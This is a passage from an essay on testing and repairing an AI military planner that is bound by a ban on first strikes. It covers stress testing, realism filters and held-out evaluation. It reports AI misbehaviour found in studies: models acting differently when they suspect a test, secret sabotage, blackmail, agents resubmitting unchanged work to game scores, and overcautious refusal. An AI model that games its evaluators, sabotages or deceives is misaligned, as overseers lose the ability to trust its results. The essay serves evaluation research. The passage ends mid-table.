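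OpenAI has reused real inputs instead of inventing them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations that users had held with an earlier model and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They measured how often each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred in the replies and compared these rates with the rates after release. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21, apparently because the simulation did not reproduce the working environment closely enough. Assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model was about as accurate overall, but the simulation did better where rates changed substantially.

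A planner's developer could do the same with requests from staff officers and from exercises. This would give a reasonable estimate of how often the planner suggests a first strike in routine work. But these records contain few crises close to war and perhaps none between nuclear powers, so the estimate would be weakest for the crises the ban is mainly meant for.

### What a coverage report should state

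A reader told only that a planner "passed 15,000 scenarios" can't tell which of these methods the developer used, or whether the result justifies stating a percentage. A useful report would group the crises by how the developer chose them. The entries below are for an imaginary planner.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Parameters and ranges | six parameters with five settings each; deadlines from one day to one year; a list of combinations ruled out as impossible |
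| Wording | English only; one template and ten paraphrases |
| Choice of crises | 125 from an array of strength 3; 10,000 random draws with every setting equally likely; 5,000 written by an attacker model |
| Runs per scenario | one for each random draw; five for each of the others; 149 more for every near miss |
| Attacker effort | name and version of the model; up to 20 revisions per crisis; access to the planner's full answers; found seven of ten planted faults |
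| Judge | missed two of 50 known breaks |
| Untested regions | deadlines under a day; crises with more than one ally; 140 of 625 cells that the search never filled |

The entry on attacker effort needs the most detail, because a search can find no violations either when the attacker is weak or when the ban is strong. Jia and colleagues give most of this detail. They name the attacker model and its randomness setting, and they repeated 180 of their scenarios with ten turns instead of four to check whether the limit affected their results. The planted faults add a direct measure of what the search can find. *M³-Test* similarly rates a set of tests by the failures it exposes rather than the share of inputs it covers.

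The list of untested regions should include both the gaps within the chosen ranges and the crises outside them, which no coverage percentage counts. For each gap, the developer should say whether the combination is impossible, whether the search failed to produce it, or whether nobody tried. If the list shows that nobody tested crises with deadlines under a day, a commander can keep the planner out of them until someone does.

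## Whether the crises found could really happen

A commander can keep the planner out of untested crises, but still has to decide what to do about the crises in which it broke the ban. Some of those may never happen. A program that searches for the worst failure tends to push every parameter to its limit, because its objective doesn't penalize extreme values.

The toy planner shows this drift. In the earlier break that needed two changes, it chose to strike by a margin of only 0.05. If the program also makes the later war certain and victory in it impossible, the margin rises to 0.60, and it keeps rising if the program can increase the ally's losses. The search therefore ends in a crisis where the planner's side knows, with a certainty no intelligence service can provide, that an attack is coming, that it will lose if it waits, and that it has no other remedy.

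Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe the same problem on the road. An oncoming car can always swerve into the wrong lane at the last moment, so a search for collisions will nearly always find one that no driver could have avoided. Recommending a strike in an absurd crisis still breaks an absolute ban, but the developer learns little from it about what the planner will recommend in service, and anyone who wants to dismiss the whole search can point to it.

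### What makes a crisis realistic

A realistic crisis has consistent facts, is likely enough to matter, and does not look like a test to the planner. A crisis can meet one of these conditions and fail another. A surprise nuclear attack by Britain on France is consistent, but so unlikely that hardly anyone needs to plan for it. A war over Taiwan is likely enough to matter, but a planner trained on dozens of published war games about Taiwan may treat the briefing as another one.

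Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, ask two similar questions about AI agents that misbehave in simulated offices: could the situation arise in real use, and would the model act the same way outside the test? A realism filter, which discards implausible scenarios, mostly addresses the first question, but the second needs separate measurements.

### Hard limits and historical crises

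The easiest filter to apply is a list of rules that no crisis may violate. For example, an army can't mobilise overnight, and a rival's forces can't double in a week. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses limits like these to test self-driving cars. A language model generates a dangerous road user based on 27 traffic regulations, 100 driving-test questions and 14 types of situation that commonly precede crashes. The program then adjusts the paths of nearby vehicles, and after each step it moves any impossible path back within feasible limits.

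Even with these limits, the cars under test collided in 82 per cent of the scenarios on average, compared with 75 per cent for the best competing method. But physical limits only rule out impossible crises and don't show whether a possible one is likely. Political limits are harder to write because governments sometimes do what everyone assumed they would not.

A stricter filter compares each scenario with recorded events. *AnchorDrive* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts simulated traffic as realistic if its speeds and accelerations statistically resemble those of real drivers. The nearest equivalent for war planners is the International Crisis Behavior project, which the political scientists Michael Brecher and Jonathan Wilkenfeld began in the 1970s. It has coded roughly 500 international crises from the end of the First World War onward. It defines a crisis as a situation in which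 a state's leaders perceive a threat to basic values, limited time to respond, and a raised chance of military hostilities. These roughly match the toy planner's stakes, a deadline, and q.

The record helps set sensible ranges and shows which features tend to occur together, but it is far too small to contain a precedent for every crisis worth testing. The six parameters with five settings each gave 15,625 crises, and 500 cases can match at most 500 of them. A filter that required an exact precedent would therefore discard at least 96.8 per cent of the crises before the planner was tested on them.

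The absence of a precedent is also weak evidence that a type of crisis won't happen. Suppose none of the 500 recorded crises combined a deadline of a few hours with an ally under attack. By the rule used earlier for zero breaks (3 divided by the number of cases), such crises could still make up 0.6 per cent of the total. At about five crises a year, that is one every 33 years, even if the future resembles the past. Few of the recorded crises were between nuclear powers, so there is least evidence about the crises in which a mistake would do the most harm.

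### Human and machine reviewers

Experts can judge crises that have no precedent. Experts wrote all the scenarios in the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, but a search that generates thousands of crises needs people to check them afterwards. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which tests how language models behave under pressure, had human reviewers filter every machine-written scenario for realism, difficulty and relevance. A separate panel of 100 people then rated the scenarios, with five raters for each, and gave them an average of 4.10 out of 5 for overall realism. Plausibility scored lower, at 3.86, which the paper attributes to scenarios that deliberately imitate attacks on a model instead of typical use.

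Five experts spending ten minutes each on every one of 10,000 crises would need more than 8,000 hours in total, so the developer would probably have them read only the crises in which the planner broke the ban or came close. The realism of a war scenario is also harder to rate than that of everyday AI use. Most people know what an ordinary chatbot request looks like, but very few have worked through a nuclear crisis, and those few may all expect the next one to resemble theirs.

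A language model can do the first round of reviewing. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make audits more realistic, because a model that recognises an audit may behave better than usual. According to a summary of *Petri 2.0*, one measure is a second model that flags implausible actions by the auditor. In *AnchorDrive*, a reviewing model sends each faulty driving plan back for revision. Revision also suits crisis scenarios, because a briefing with one impossible date may be a good test once the date is corrected.

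If a model has to approve each crisis as realistic, the search will also find that model's mistakes. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) used a model to judge whether answers encouraged self-harm, and the search found that it counted advice to put ice on skin. They had people label the answers the search turned up, then revised the judge's instructions until its verdicts consistently matched the labels. A realism reviewer would need to be tested and revised in the same way. For instance, it might accept any briefing that cites three intelligence sources, however absurd the claim they support.

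### Putting likelihood into the search

All these filters can run after the search, but by then the program may have spent most of its effort on absurd crises. Adaptive stress testing instead builds likelihood into the objective. Lee and colleagues used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In their simulation, a program controls the disturbances, which here are the ordinary manoeuvres the pilots make when they aren't following the system's advice. It looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure:

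maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ | sₙ), subject to s_end ∈ E

Here xₜ is the disturbance at step t, sₜ is the state of the simulation at that step, s_end is the final state, and E is the set of failures. The failure in this case was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

The program learns by trial and error from a score with three parts:

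| Moment | Score |
|---|---|
| Each step before the end | log p(xₜ \| sₜ) |
| The simulation ends in a failure | a fixed bonus |
| The simulation ends without a failure | minus the distance by which the aircraft missed each other |

The logarithm is close to zero for a very likely event and strongly negative for a rare one. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so among sequences that end in a failure, the most likely one scores highest. The gap between the bonus and the penalty has to be large, or the program would score best by producing ordinary flights in which nothing goes wrong.

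Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found near collisions in 18. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found none. Among encounters with three aircraft, the search found cases where all three received the same instruction and so gained no vertical separation. The designers already knew of this rare fault and were working on it.

To use adaptive stress testing on a war planner, the developer would describe a crisis as a series of events and estimate the probability of each, given the events before it. Suppose the planner breaks the ban at the end of two different crises. In the first, an ally mobilises (0.2), talks then collapse (0.3), and analysts sharply raise their forecast of the rival's growth (0.1). The probability of all three is 0.006, and the logarithms of the three probabilities add up to −5.1. In the second, a defector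 brings complete proof of an attack that only a strike can stop. If the probability of that is 0.0001, its logarithm is −9.2. Adaptive stress testing would rank the first crisis higher because it is 60 times as likely, while a search for the largest margin would probably rank the second higher.

The numbers in this example are guesses, which is the method's main weakness for war planning. If the developer overestimated each of the first three probabilities threefold, the true chance of that crisis would be about 0.0002. If the defector were also three times as likely as assumed, the order would reverse. Lee and colleagues had a statistical model of pilots' behaviour, built from radar data from the whole American airspace. Even so, they judged that sudden aggressive manoeuvres were rarer than the model predicted, because the simulation left out the early alerts that make pilots aware of nearby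 traffic.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the probability of any other single failure. They also warn that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario and can settle on a failure that is only the most likely among similar failures, in which case the limit doesn't hold. Many crises, each less likely than the one reported, could also add up to a considerable risk.

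In a variation of their search, Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X alongside the older system it was meant to replace and looked for encounters in which only ACAS X failed. They found 28 cases among 27,000 flight paths. Someone testing a war planner could similarly look for crises in which it recommends a strike but a second, more cautious planner does not. That would exclude crises so extreme that almost any adviser would attack, without anyone having to estimate how likely they were. The comparison would miss any weakness that the two planners share.

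### Ordinary prompts that cause rare failures

Assigning probabilities to the wording of a briefing is even harder. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has instead trained attacker models to write prompts that read naturally. An earlier project, *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), trained models to write prompts that lead to a chosen behaviour. The prompts elicited harmful answers on every item in part of a standard test and false statements 85 per cent of the time. Such high success rates show that the attacker is strong, but people might still never write such prompts.

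Transluce's *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025) added the requirement that the prompts be realistic. A search for rare behaviour also needs something like a near-miss score. Transluce uses the propensity bound, which 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* describes as a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's answers meet a written criterion. The attacker uses this bound to guide its search, which found, among other things, models that encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming messages.

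In July 2026 Chowdhury and colleagues published a catalogue of more than 1,300 such patterns in six openly available models. They ran the prompts many more times to estimate how often each behaviour occurs. Some appeared in 1 per cent of answers and others in nearly all. None of the examples they highlight involves military advice, but the approach would transfer easily. A developer could train the attacker to write briefings in the style of a real headquarters and use the bound to look for briefings that make a first strike slightly more likely.

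A natural-looking prompt may still never occur in exactly that form. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches over categories of request, such as requests in a certain language about a certain subject. Anthropic describes these categories as a middle ground between fixed tests, which miss rare failures, and optimised prompts, which are too specific to appear in real use. For a war planner, a category might be "an ally asks for help within a week, and the main evidence comes from one source". The program would write many briefings that fit this description and measure how often the planner breaks the ban. A failure across the whole category is more likely to matter than a failure on one perfectly tuned briefing, and an officer can recognise the category when it comes up.

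### What a strict filter throws away

A realism filter based on the views of intelligence experts at the time would have discarded two real crises in which leaders had to decide whether to strike first. In September 1962, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to base nuclear missiles in Cuba. Less than a month later, a spy plane photographed the missile sites, and several of President Kennedy's advisers urged him to bomb them. In October 1973, Israeli military intelligence thought an attack by Egypt and Syria was improbable until shortly before it came. On the morning of the attack, Israel's government considered striking first and decided against it.

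The loss from filtering out unrealistic crises depends on how strict the filter is. In this invented example, a search tested 10,000 crises, and reviewers scored each for realism from 1 to 5. The last column shows how many of the breaches of the ban occurred in crises that could really arise, a number nobody would know in practice.

| Realism score | Crises tested | Breaks | Breaks in crises that could really arise |
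|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 6,000 | 17 | 8 |
| 2–3 | 3,000 | 91 | 10 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 92 | 2 |

A strict filter that keeps only scores of 4 and 5 leaves the developer 17 breaks to study. Nearly half of them matter, but the filter loses 12 of the 20 that do. A loose filter that keeps scores of 2 and above loses only two, but it leaves 108 breaks to read, five in six of them irrelevant. At half an hour each, the extra 91 would take about 46 hours. That seems worthwhile for finding ten more real weaknesses, especially since the crises that surprise the reviewers will probably surprise the officers too.

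The choice of filter also affects how often the planner appears to break the ban. It did so in 0.3 per cent of the most realistic crises and 9 per cent of the least realistic ones, so a developer who reports only the first group can make the planner look much safer. Reporting the breaks separately for each band of realism scores avoids this. The developer could require a repair or a restriction for any break in the top band, have experts look for a believable route to each crisis in the middle band, and keep the bottom band on file. When events cast doubt on an old assumption, reviewers can rescore the stored crises without repeating the search. Crises should be deleted only if their facts contradict each other and someone has already tried to correct them.

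A strict filter does even more harm if it runs during the search, because a program that changes one parameter at a time may have to pass through an unlikely crisis to reach a likely one. For example, it may first double the rival's forces and then add the alliance that explains the growth. If the filter deletes the first version, the program never reaches the second. Lowering an unlikely crisis's score instead of deleting it lets the search continue through it.

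### Planners that suspect a test

A believable crisis may still look like a test to the planner. If the planner recommends restraint only because it thinks someone is checking, the search will make it look safer than it is. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, measures whether a model mentions being tested without being prompted, and whether it can tell tests from real use when asked. Its examples of real use are records of the institute's own staff working with Claude Code.

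The same study warns that some tasks can reveal a test however well the details are written. Many of the risks that testers care about arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet, so a model given such work can reasonably suspect a test. A planner that works at a headquarters every day has less reason to be suspicious when asked whether to bomb a nuclear-armed country than a general-purpose model does.

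Realistic details do make audits harder to tell from real use. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real instructions, tool descriptions and code from working systems. They then measured how often a model comparing an audit with a real conversation mistook the audit for the real one, where 50 per cent would mean it could not tell them apart. The rate rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent, but the models under test cheated on their coding tasks about as often as before. In this case, at least, the less realistic audits had not been badly misleading.

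The measure is unstable. *Measuring eval awareness* found that the same conversation could win or lose depending on whether it came first or second in the pair. Models also correctly identified a test when they read it alone but were less certain when they read it beside a second conversation. A developer who uses this measure should at least alternate the order of the conversations.

Another approach is to suppress the model's suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic did this for the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report published with the model, by weakening the internal activity associated with recognising a test. According to the passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model then cooperated somewhat more with misuse and with harmful instructions from its operator, while its other behaviour changed little. Anthropic suggests that the model may behave worse when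 it believes a situation is real, or that suspecting a test may be part of how it notices misuse, in which case the suspicion would also help in real use.

Results were similar for Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of its system card, reports internal signs that the model suspected a test in about 29 per cent of audits. Weakening those signs again increased cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions, but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Measures of suspicion sometimes conflict. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that the model mentioned being tested more often than other recent models, although the Petri results pointed the other way and Anthropic believed those results were wrong.

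A model that suspects it is being tested may still misbehave, so a developer can't assume that a suspicious war planner will behave well. Lynch and colleagues ran a scenario 20 times on each of 12 models, in which an AI agent objects to an experiment at its own company and can secretly sabotage it. In 12 of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro said that the situation might be a test. It did this more than any other model, and it also secretly sabotaged the experiment far more often than the others. The sabotage occurred in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. These numbers are too small to show whether suspicion made sabotage more or less likely.

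None of these measurements concerns military scenarios. The closest example among the studies discussed here is Touchent's nuclear decision, which the prompt openly presented as a game. For a war planner, the increase in cooperation with harmful instructions is the most worrying result, since an aggressive order from a commander could work much like a harmful instruction. It is not yet known whether recognising a test makes a planner keep a ban on striking first.

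Unlike office assistants, AI war planners will mostly be used in exercises, because armed forces rehearse crises far more often than they live through them. A planner in service that assumes every crisis is an exercise will therefore nearly always be right, but in a real crisis it could recommend a strike on the assumption that the strike is harmless. Removing every sign of a test from the search would not solve this problem, because the planner could still mistake a real crisis for an exercise.

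A developer can test for both errors by running the same crisis in three versions. One carries the label that armed forces put on exercise messages, one has no label, and one is marked as real. If the planner breaks the ban more often in the version marked as real, the exercises have made it look safer than it is. If it breaks the ban more often under the exercise label, it may do the same in a real crisis that it mistakes for a drill.

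## Whether fixing the failures found makes the planner safer

Once reviewers have decided which violations of the ban could really happen, the developer will want to stop the planner from recommending those strikes. This may take a few minutes if adding a sentence to the planner's instructions is enough, or weeks if the model needs retraining. The repaired planner will probably pass the crises it used to fail. Establishing whether it will also follow the ban in crises nobody has tried is much harder.

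### The repair loop

The developer first groups the confirmed breaks by their apparent cause, then changes the planner and reruns the old breaks to check that the change worked. Next, the program searches again, since the old crises can't reveal any weakness that the developer doesn't already know about. The loop continues until a new search finds too little to justify its cost. In symbols, the developer is trying to solve

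min over θ of ( max over x in X of Pr[J(π_θ(x)) = 1] )

where θ stands for everything the developer can change about the planner, and the other symbols mean the same as in the earlier formula for the search. The inner part finds the crisis most likely to produce a break, and the outer part changes the planner to make that break less likely. But no search is sure to find the true maximum. The developer therefore lowers the worst risk found, and a worse one elsewhere may stay exactly as it was.

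The fix depends on the form of the ban. The developer has to reword an instruction, or add training examples with restrained answers to correct a trained disposition. If a filter let through a plan for the "protective occupation" of an ally's ports, the developer can block that phrase, but the same invasion may appear in the next plan as a "stabilisation deployment". A list of permitted actions would stop both, though it would also block useful actions that nobody thought to list.

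### A patch that passes every old test

The toy planner shows how a repair can pass every old test and still leave the weakness in place. In the earlier search (q = 0.5, k = 0.3), the planner struck whenever the loss from failing an ally (a) was larger than the chance of winning later (p₁). The search covered values of p₁ from 0.1 to 0.4 and values of a only up to 0.2, so every break had p₁ below 0.2. A developer who reads the list of breaks will notice this pattern and may add a rule against striking when p₁ is below 0.2. A second search over the same range then finds no breaks.

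The patch fails as soon as a can go above 0.2. At p₁ = 0.21 and a = 0.25, striking is worth 0.20 and waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (0.21 − 0.2 − 0.25) = 0.18, so the planner strikes. The developer has overfitted the patch by fixing the breaks on the list without fixing their cause.

The developer could instead strengthen the ban from k = 0.3 to k = 0.36, which also removes every break in the searched range. The table compares the two repairs. Its last row gives the share of crises that end in a strike when a can take any value up to 0.3 and all combinations are equally likely.

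| Crisis (q = 0.5) | Original planner | Rule for p₁ below 0.2 | Ban raised to k = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ = 0.10, a = 0.20 | strike | wait | wait |
| p₁ = 0.21, a = 0.25 | strike | strike | wait |
| p₁ = 0.10, a = 0.30 | strike | wait | strike |
| Share of the wider range | 22% | 5.6% | 3.6% |

Both repairs make the planner safer in the wider range of crises, but each leaves some breaks of the ban, and not the same ones. Both repaired planners get a perfect score on the old search. Testing them on a random sample of crises held back from the old range would not have revealed the remaining breaks either, because both planners pass all of those crises.

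### Changing the prompt

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* tested some of the easiest fixes available. The researchers had Mistral-7B, a small model, play all eight countries in the game designed by Rivera and colleagues. They chose this model because it had little safety training, which should have made it harder to restrain. They either lowered its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, or added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. One addition summarised research on escalation. Two others had the model write private thoughts before acting, one about balancing its objectives against the risk of provoking others and the other about ways to de-escalate.

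Each action in the game has a score, from −2 for steps towards peace to 60 for nuclear escalation. The table shows the average over ten games for each change.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Thoughts on objectives and risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
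| Thoughts on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

With the de-escalation prompt, which added one sentence, nuclear actions fell from about six over the ten games to none. But the researchers ran every version in the same neutral starting scenario, although the original game also had versions starting with an invasion and a cyberattack. The results can't show whether the prompt would still work in those, let alone in a crisis that an attacker had designed to defeat it. The countries also kept escalating, though more slowly, with an average score on the last day of 6.5 with the prompt and 11.1 without it.

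Asking a model to think first doesn't always make it less aggressive. Claude Sonnet launched more often when Touchent told it to write out its analysis in English. The prompt that worked best on Mistral-7B specified what to think about, which may explain the difference, but the models and games also differed.

Lowering the temperature could even make the planner more likely to recommend a strike in some crises. A model at a very low temperature nearly always gives its most likely answer. If a planner recommends a strike in 20 per cent of runs of one crisis and 60 per cent of runs of another, a low temperature might bring the first close to zero and the second close to 100. If most crises were like the first, the average strike rate could fall even though strikes became more likely in the most dangerous crises.

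### Retraining on generated failures

Researchers working on self-driving cars have gone as far as retraining the driving system on the failures they find. Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPHINX* that a developer learns too little from a crash alone, because crashes that look equally bad can have different causes. Their program therefore starts by diagnosing the failure. It records which parts of the camera image influenced the driving system, how uncertain the system was and how abruptly it changed its steering or braking. A model that reads both images and text then describes what went wrong.

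In one case, a vehicle approached on the wrong side of the road. The vehicle was visible in the image, but the driving system kept accelerating and braked only in the last frame before the collision. The program generated new scenarios based on this late reaction, for example by keeping the oncoming vehicle and changing the buildings behind it. It rejected scenarios that were physically impossible, broke traffic rules or no longer produced the diagnosed failure. After retraining on the original data and the new scenarios, the system braked early and steadily.

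Do and colleagues retrained four driving systems with the scenario generator SPHINX and, for comparison, with two earlier generators. Before retraining, the systems completed an average of 30 per cent of the dangerous test scenarios without an infraction. The average rose to 50 and 65 per cent after retraining with the earlier generators, and to 90 per cent with SPHINX.

A diagnosis would help with a war planner too. One planner may recommend a strike because it takes a doubtful report as proof of an attack, and another because it thinks the fall of an ally outweighs the ban. Training in how to weigh evidence would not fix the second planner.

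Do and colleagues conclude that SPHINX does not overfit, but their evidence is weak. They built the test set by pooling scenarios from all three generators, so some test scenarios came from the same generator as the training data. The other two generators supplied some unfamiliar scenarios, but Do and colleagues don't break down the results by generator. The test covered five kinds of danger, such as sudden braking and wrong-way drivers, and they don't report leaving any of these out of the training. They also don't report results on ordinary roads, where a car trained on dangerous scenarios might brake unnecessarily.

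### When safety training carries over

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes overfitting in a language model. Anthropic had tests in which an AI agent could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a colleague for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of them. The researchers trained it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the assistant always behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15 per cent. When the training answers also included the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with more such examples it fell to about 1 per cent.

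Training on scenarios that resembled the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, even though the test results looked like a successful repair. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it removes little misbehaviour and makes the rest harder to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations very different from the tests it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

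Training worked better with examples in which a person asks the model for advice about an ethical dilemma they face, and the model gives a careful answer based on Anthropic's written principles. These examples matched the best result from the imitation scenarios with about 1/28 as much text, and they also did best in the audits.

Training the planner on the crises found by the search, paired with restrained answers, would be the equivalent of the approach that generalised badly. The more promising approach would include training on conversations in which the planner explains to an officer why a rival's growth does not justify attacking now. However, a planner that has learned the reasons for a ban may also conclude that they don't apply in an extreme crisis. Nobody appears to have tested which approach works better for a military ban.

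Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, automated the repair itself. AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods for ten kinds of failure, including deception and power-seeking. They tried each method on a small open model for about 30 minutes, saw its scores and proposed another. Each method's score came from three to five tests of the same failure, and for each test the researchers calculated

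share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

where 1 is a perfect score. They combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the root. If a method closes 80 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on a third, the ordinary average is 53 per cent but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore can't succeed by repairing only the easy part.

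For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for wider testing did better than no training in nearly all the Petri audits, and they worked on larger models.

The variety of tests seems to have been essential. When the agents could optimise against only one test of whether a model obeys instructions hidden in its input, their best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that test. It closed only 2 per cent of the gap on a second test and made the model worse on a third, widening the gap by 12 per cent. Chen and colleagues repeated this with three tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, and again almost none of the improvement carried over. A set of crises from one attacker model, in one style of briefing, could easily be as narrow as a single test. Someone repairing a ban could apply the geometric mean to the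 share of breaks removed in each type of crisis. A repair that removed 90 per cent of the breaks involving deadlines but none of those involving allies would score zero.

Chen and colleagues chose unseen tests that had different settings from the training tests but involved the same mechanism, because a model that lies under pressure may need a different fix from one that lies when told to. Their results therefore suggest that a fix for planners that strike first near a deadline could work in new deadline crises, but not that it would help when an ally is under attack.

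Better scores on the known tests also stopped predicting better behaviour past some point. In the audits for deception, where lower is safer, one of the worst methods scored 8.1, a mid-ranked method 5.4, and the winner 5.7. Chen and colleagues treat this as an open question because they audited only a few methods.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about handing such research to AI agents. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that on tasks that are hard to supervise, people and agents may overlook the same errors and wrongly believe that the repair has worked. Chen and colleagues accept this for open-ended research but consider their own task safer because fixed tests decide whether a method succeeds. Training a planner to obey an absolute ban is close to that kind of task, since a judge can check whether the target has attacked. A ban on only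 preventive strikes depends on disputed judgments about whether an attack is imminent, so automatic retraining could make the planner better at persuading the judge that one is.

### A planner that refuses too much

A planner that refuses every military question never breaks the ban, but it also gives commanders no help when their country is attacked. A developer who counts only violations would miss this problem and consider the planner completely fixed.

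Retraining can easily push a model in this direction. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model refuse too many harmless requests. On one test of harmful requests, the rejected methods closed 80 per cent of the gap and the accepted ones 29 per cent; on another, the figures were 95 and 43 per cent. The repairs that looked best on these tests were often the least useful. One rejected method left a model that answered only 6 per cent of the harmless requests. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* can't rule out a similar problem, because the game did not measure whether the calmer countries still achieved their objectives.

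*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) offers a starting point for measuring excessive refusal. The researchers knew of no earlier tests of how often models refuse military questions, so they built three sets of questions that soldiers might realistically ask and that current models were likely to refuse. They classified the answers by combining a check for typical refusal phrases with a language model's judgment. The phrase check alone could not distinguish a flat refusal from a polite evasion or a lack of information, and the language model alone counted many complete answers as refusals.

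The most useful test of a first-strike ban would be pairs of briefings that differ only in whether the rival has already attacked. The planner should propose no attack if the rival hasn't attacked, and give a usable plan for defence if it has. A planner that proposes no use of force in either case has probably learned to avoid certain words or situations instead of learning the ban. The same pairs could serve as training examples. One of the methods for reducing deception that Chen and colleagues describe trains the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a planted statement is true, so the model has to respond to its truth.

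The developer should also test the planner on ordinary work, such as planning an evacuation or moving fuel, to check whether it still follows instructions. Scores for following precise instructions fell after all ten of Chen and colleagues' main repairs, in five cases by about 10 to 12 points. Their check would have missed most drops smaller than about 11 points. If the ban on striking first is itself an instruction, a repair that makes the planner worse at following instructions could also make it more likely to break the ban.

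### How to test a repair

Because random samples from the old search are too easy a test, the developer should hold out whole types of crisis. Suppose the search found the planner breaking the ban in six types: false warnings, growing rivals, threatened allies, deadlines, blockades and cyberattacks. The developer retrains the planner on five types and tests it on the sixth, then repeats the process from the original planner until each type has been held out once. If the planner obeys the ban only in the types it trained on, the fix doesn't generalise, and its success on the old failures is little evidence that it will obey the ban in a new type of crisis.

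The types of crisis need to be defined by what causes the planner to strike first. If the developer leaves every Arctic crisis out of training but includes threatened allies everywhere else, an Arctic crisis about a threatened ally will still be similar to the training examples.

The attacker and judge should also be new. An attacker that helped find the old breaks will tend to search similar scenarios. And if the old judge's verdicts guided the retraining, the planner may have learned to describe first strikes in terms that this judge doesn't flag, such as "retaliation". A model from another company, with a different search method and no access to the old breaks, would be a better test. Chen and colleagues used Claude models to design the repairs, conduct the audits and judge them. These were different versions, but they may miss the same failures.

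After Anthropic reported substantial progress on its blackmail tests, Lynch and colleagues wrote different simulations and found four other kinds of failure in models from several companies, including secret changes to code and help with fraud. They caution that a model's low failure rate may only mean that they did not find the version of a scenario that would make it fail.

Finally, someone outside the development team should write a sealed set of crises that the developer opens only once, after choosing a repair. Otherwise, the developer can mistake a lucky test result for a successful repair. Suppose a developer tries 20 repairs, each of which leaves a 2 per cent chance of a break in each run, and tests each repair with 100 runs. Each repair has a 13 per cent chance of showing no breaks, and there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 will show none. The developer would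 naturally choose that one. Some of the AI agents studied by Chen and colleagues exploited luck on purpose. In 26 of the 39 confirmed cases of cheating, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method and hoped for a better score.

A held-out test also stops being independent once its results influence a decision. Chen and colleagues used theirs to choose among the leading methods, so their final test was the Petri audits, which had played no part in that choice. A developer who opens the sealed set, finds that the planner breaks the ban, and fixes the failure will also need a new sealed set.

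### What a falling break rate can mean

If the search finds 40 violations of the ban in 5,000 crises before the repair and four after it, the planner may be safer, the attacker may have become less effective, or the planner may have learned to recognise the test.

Retraining the planner can make the search program less effective even if nobody changes the program, because the search depends on near-miss scores. If the planner learns never to mention a strike unless it recommends one, those scores drop to zero and the program has nothing to guide its search, so it may miss scenarios in which the planner still breaks the ban.

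Planted faults can reveal this problem. Suppose the attacker found eight of ten planted faults in the original planner but only one of ten in the repaired one. Dividing the 40 breaks found before the repair and the four found after it by these rates gives estimates of about 50 and 40 findable breaks, a much smaller improvement than the raw counts suggest. Ten planted faults give only a rough estimate, but it is enough to show that claiming a tenfold improvement would be unjustified.

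Retraining on the crises the search found may also teach the planner to recognize tests. Those crises may share a template, an invented country or the attacker model's style, and the planner could learn to hold fire only when it sees those features. When Chen and colleagues repaired larger models, they rejected any method that made the models more aware of being evaluated. A war planner's developer could do the same, and could also rewrite the crises in which the planner broke the ban, using the style of a real headquarters, to check whether it breaks the ban again.

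The table shows what a developer would expect to see under each explanation.

| Explanation | A fresh attacker finds | Planted faults | Crises marked as real |
|---|---|---|---|
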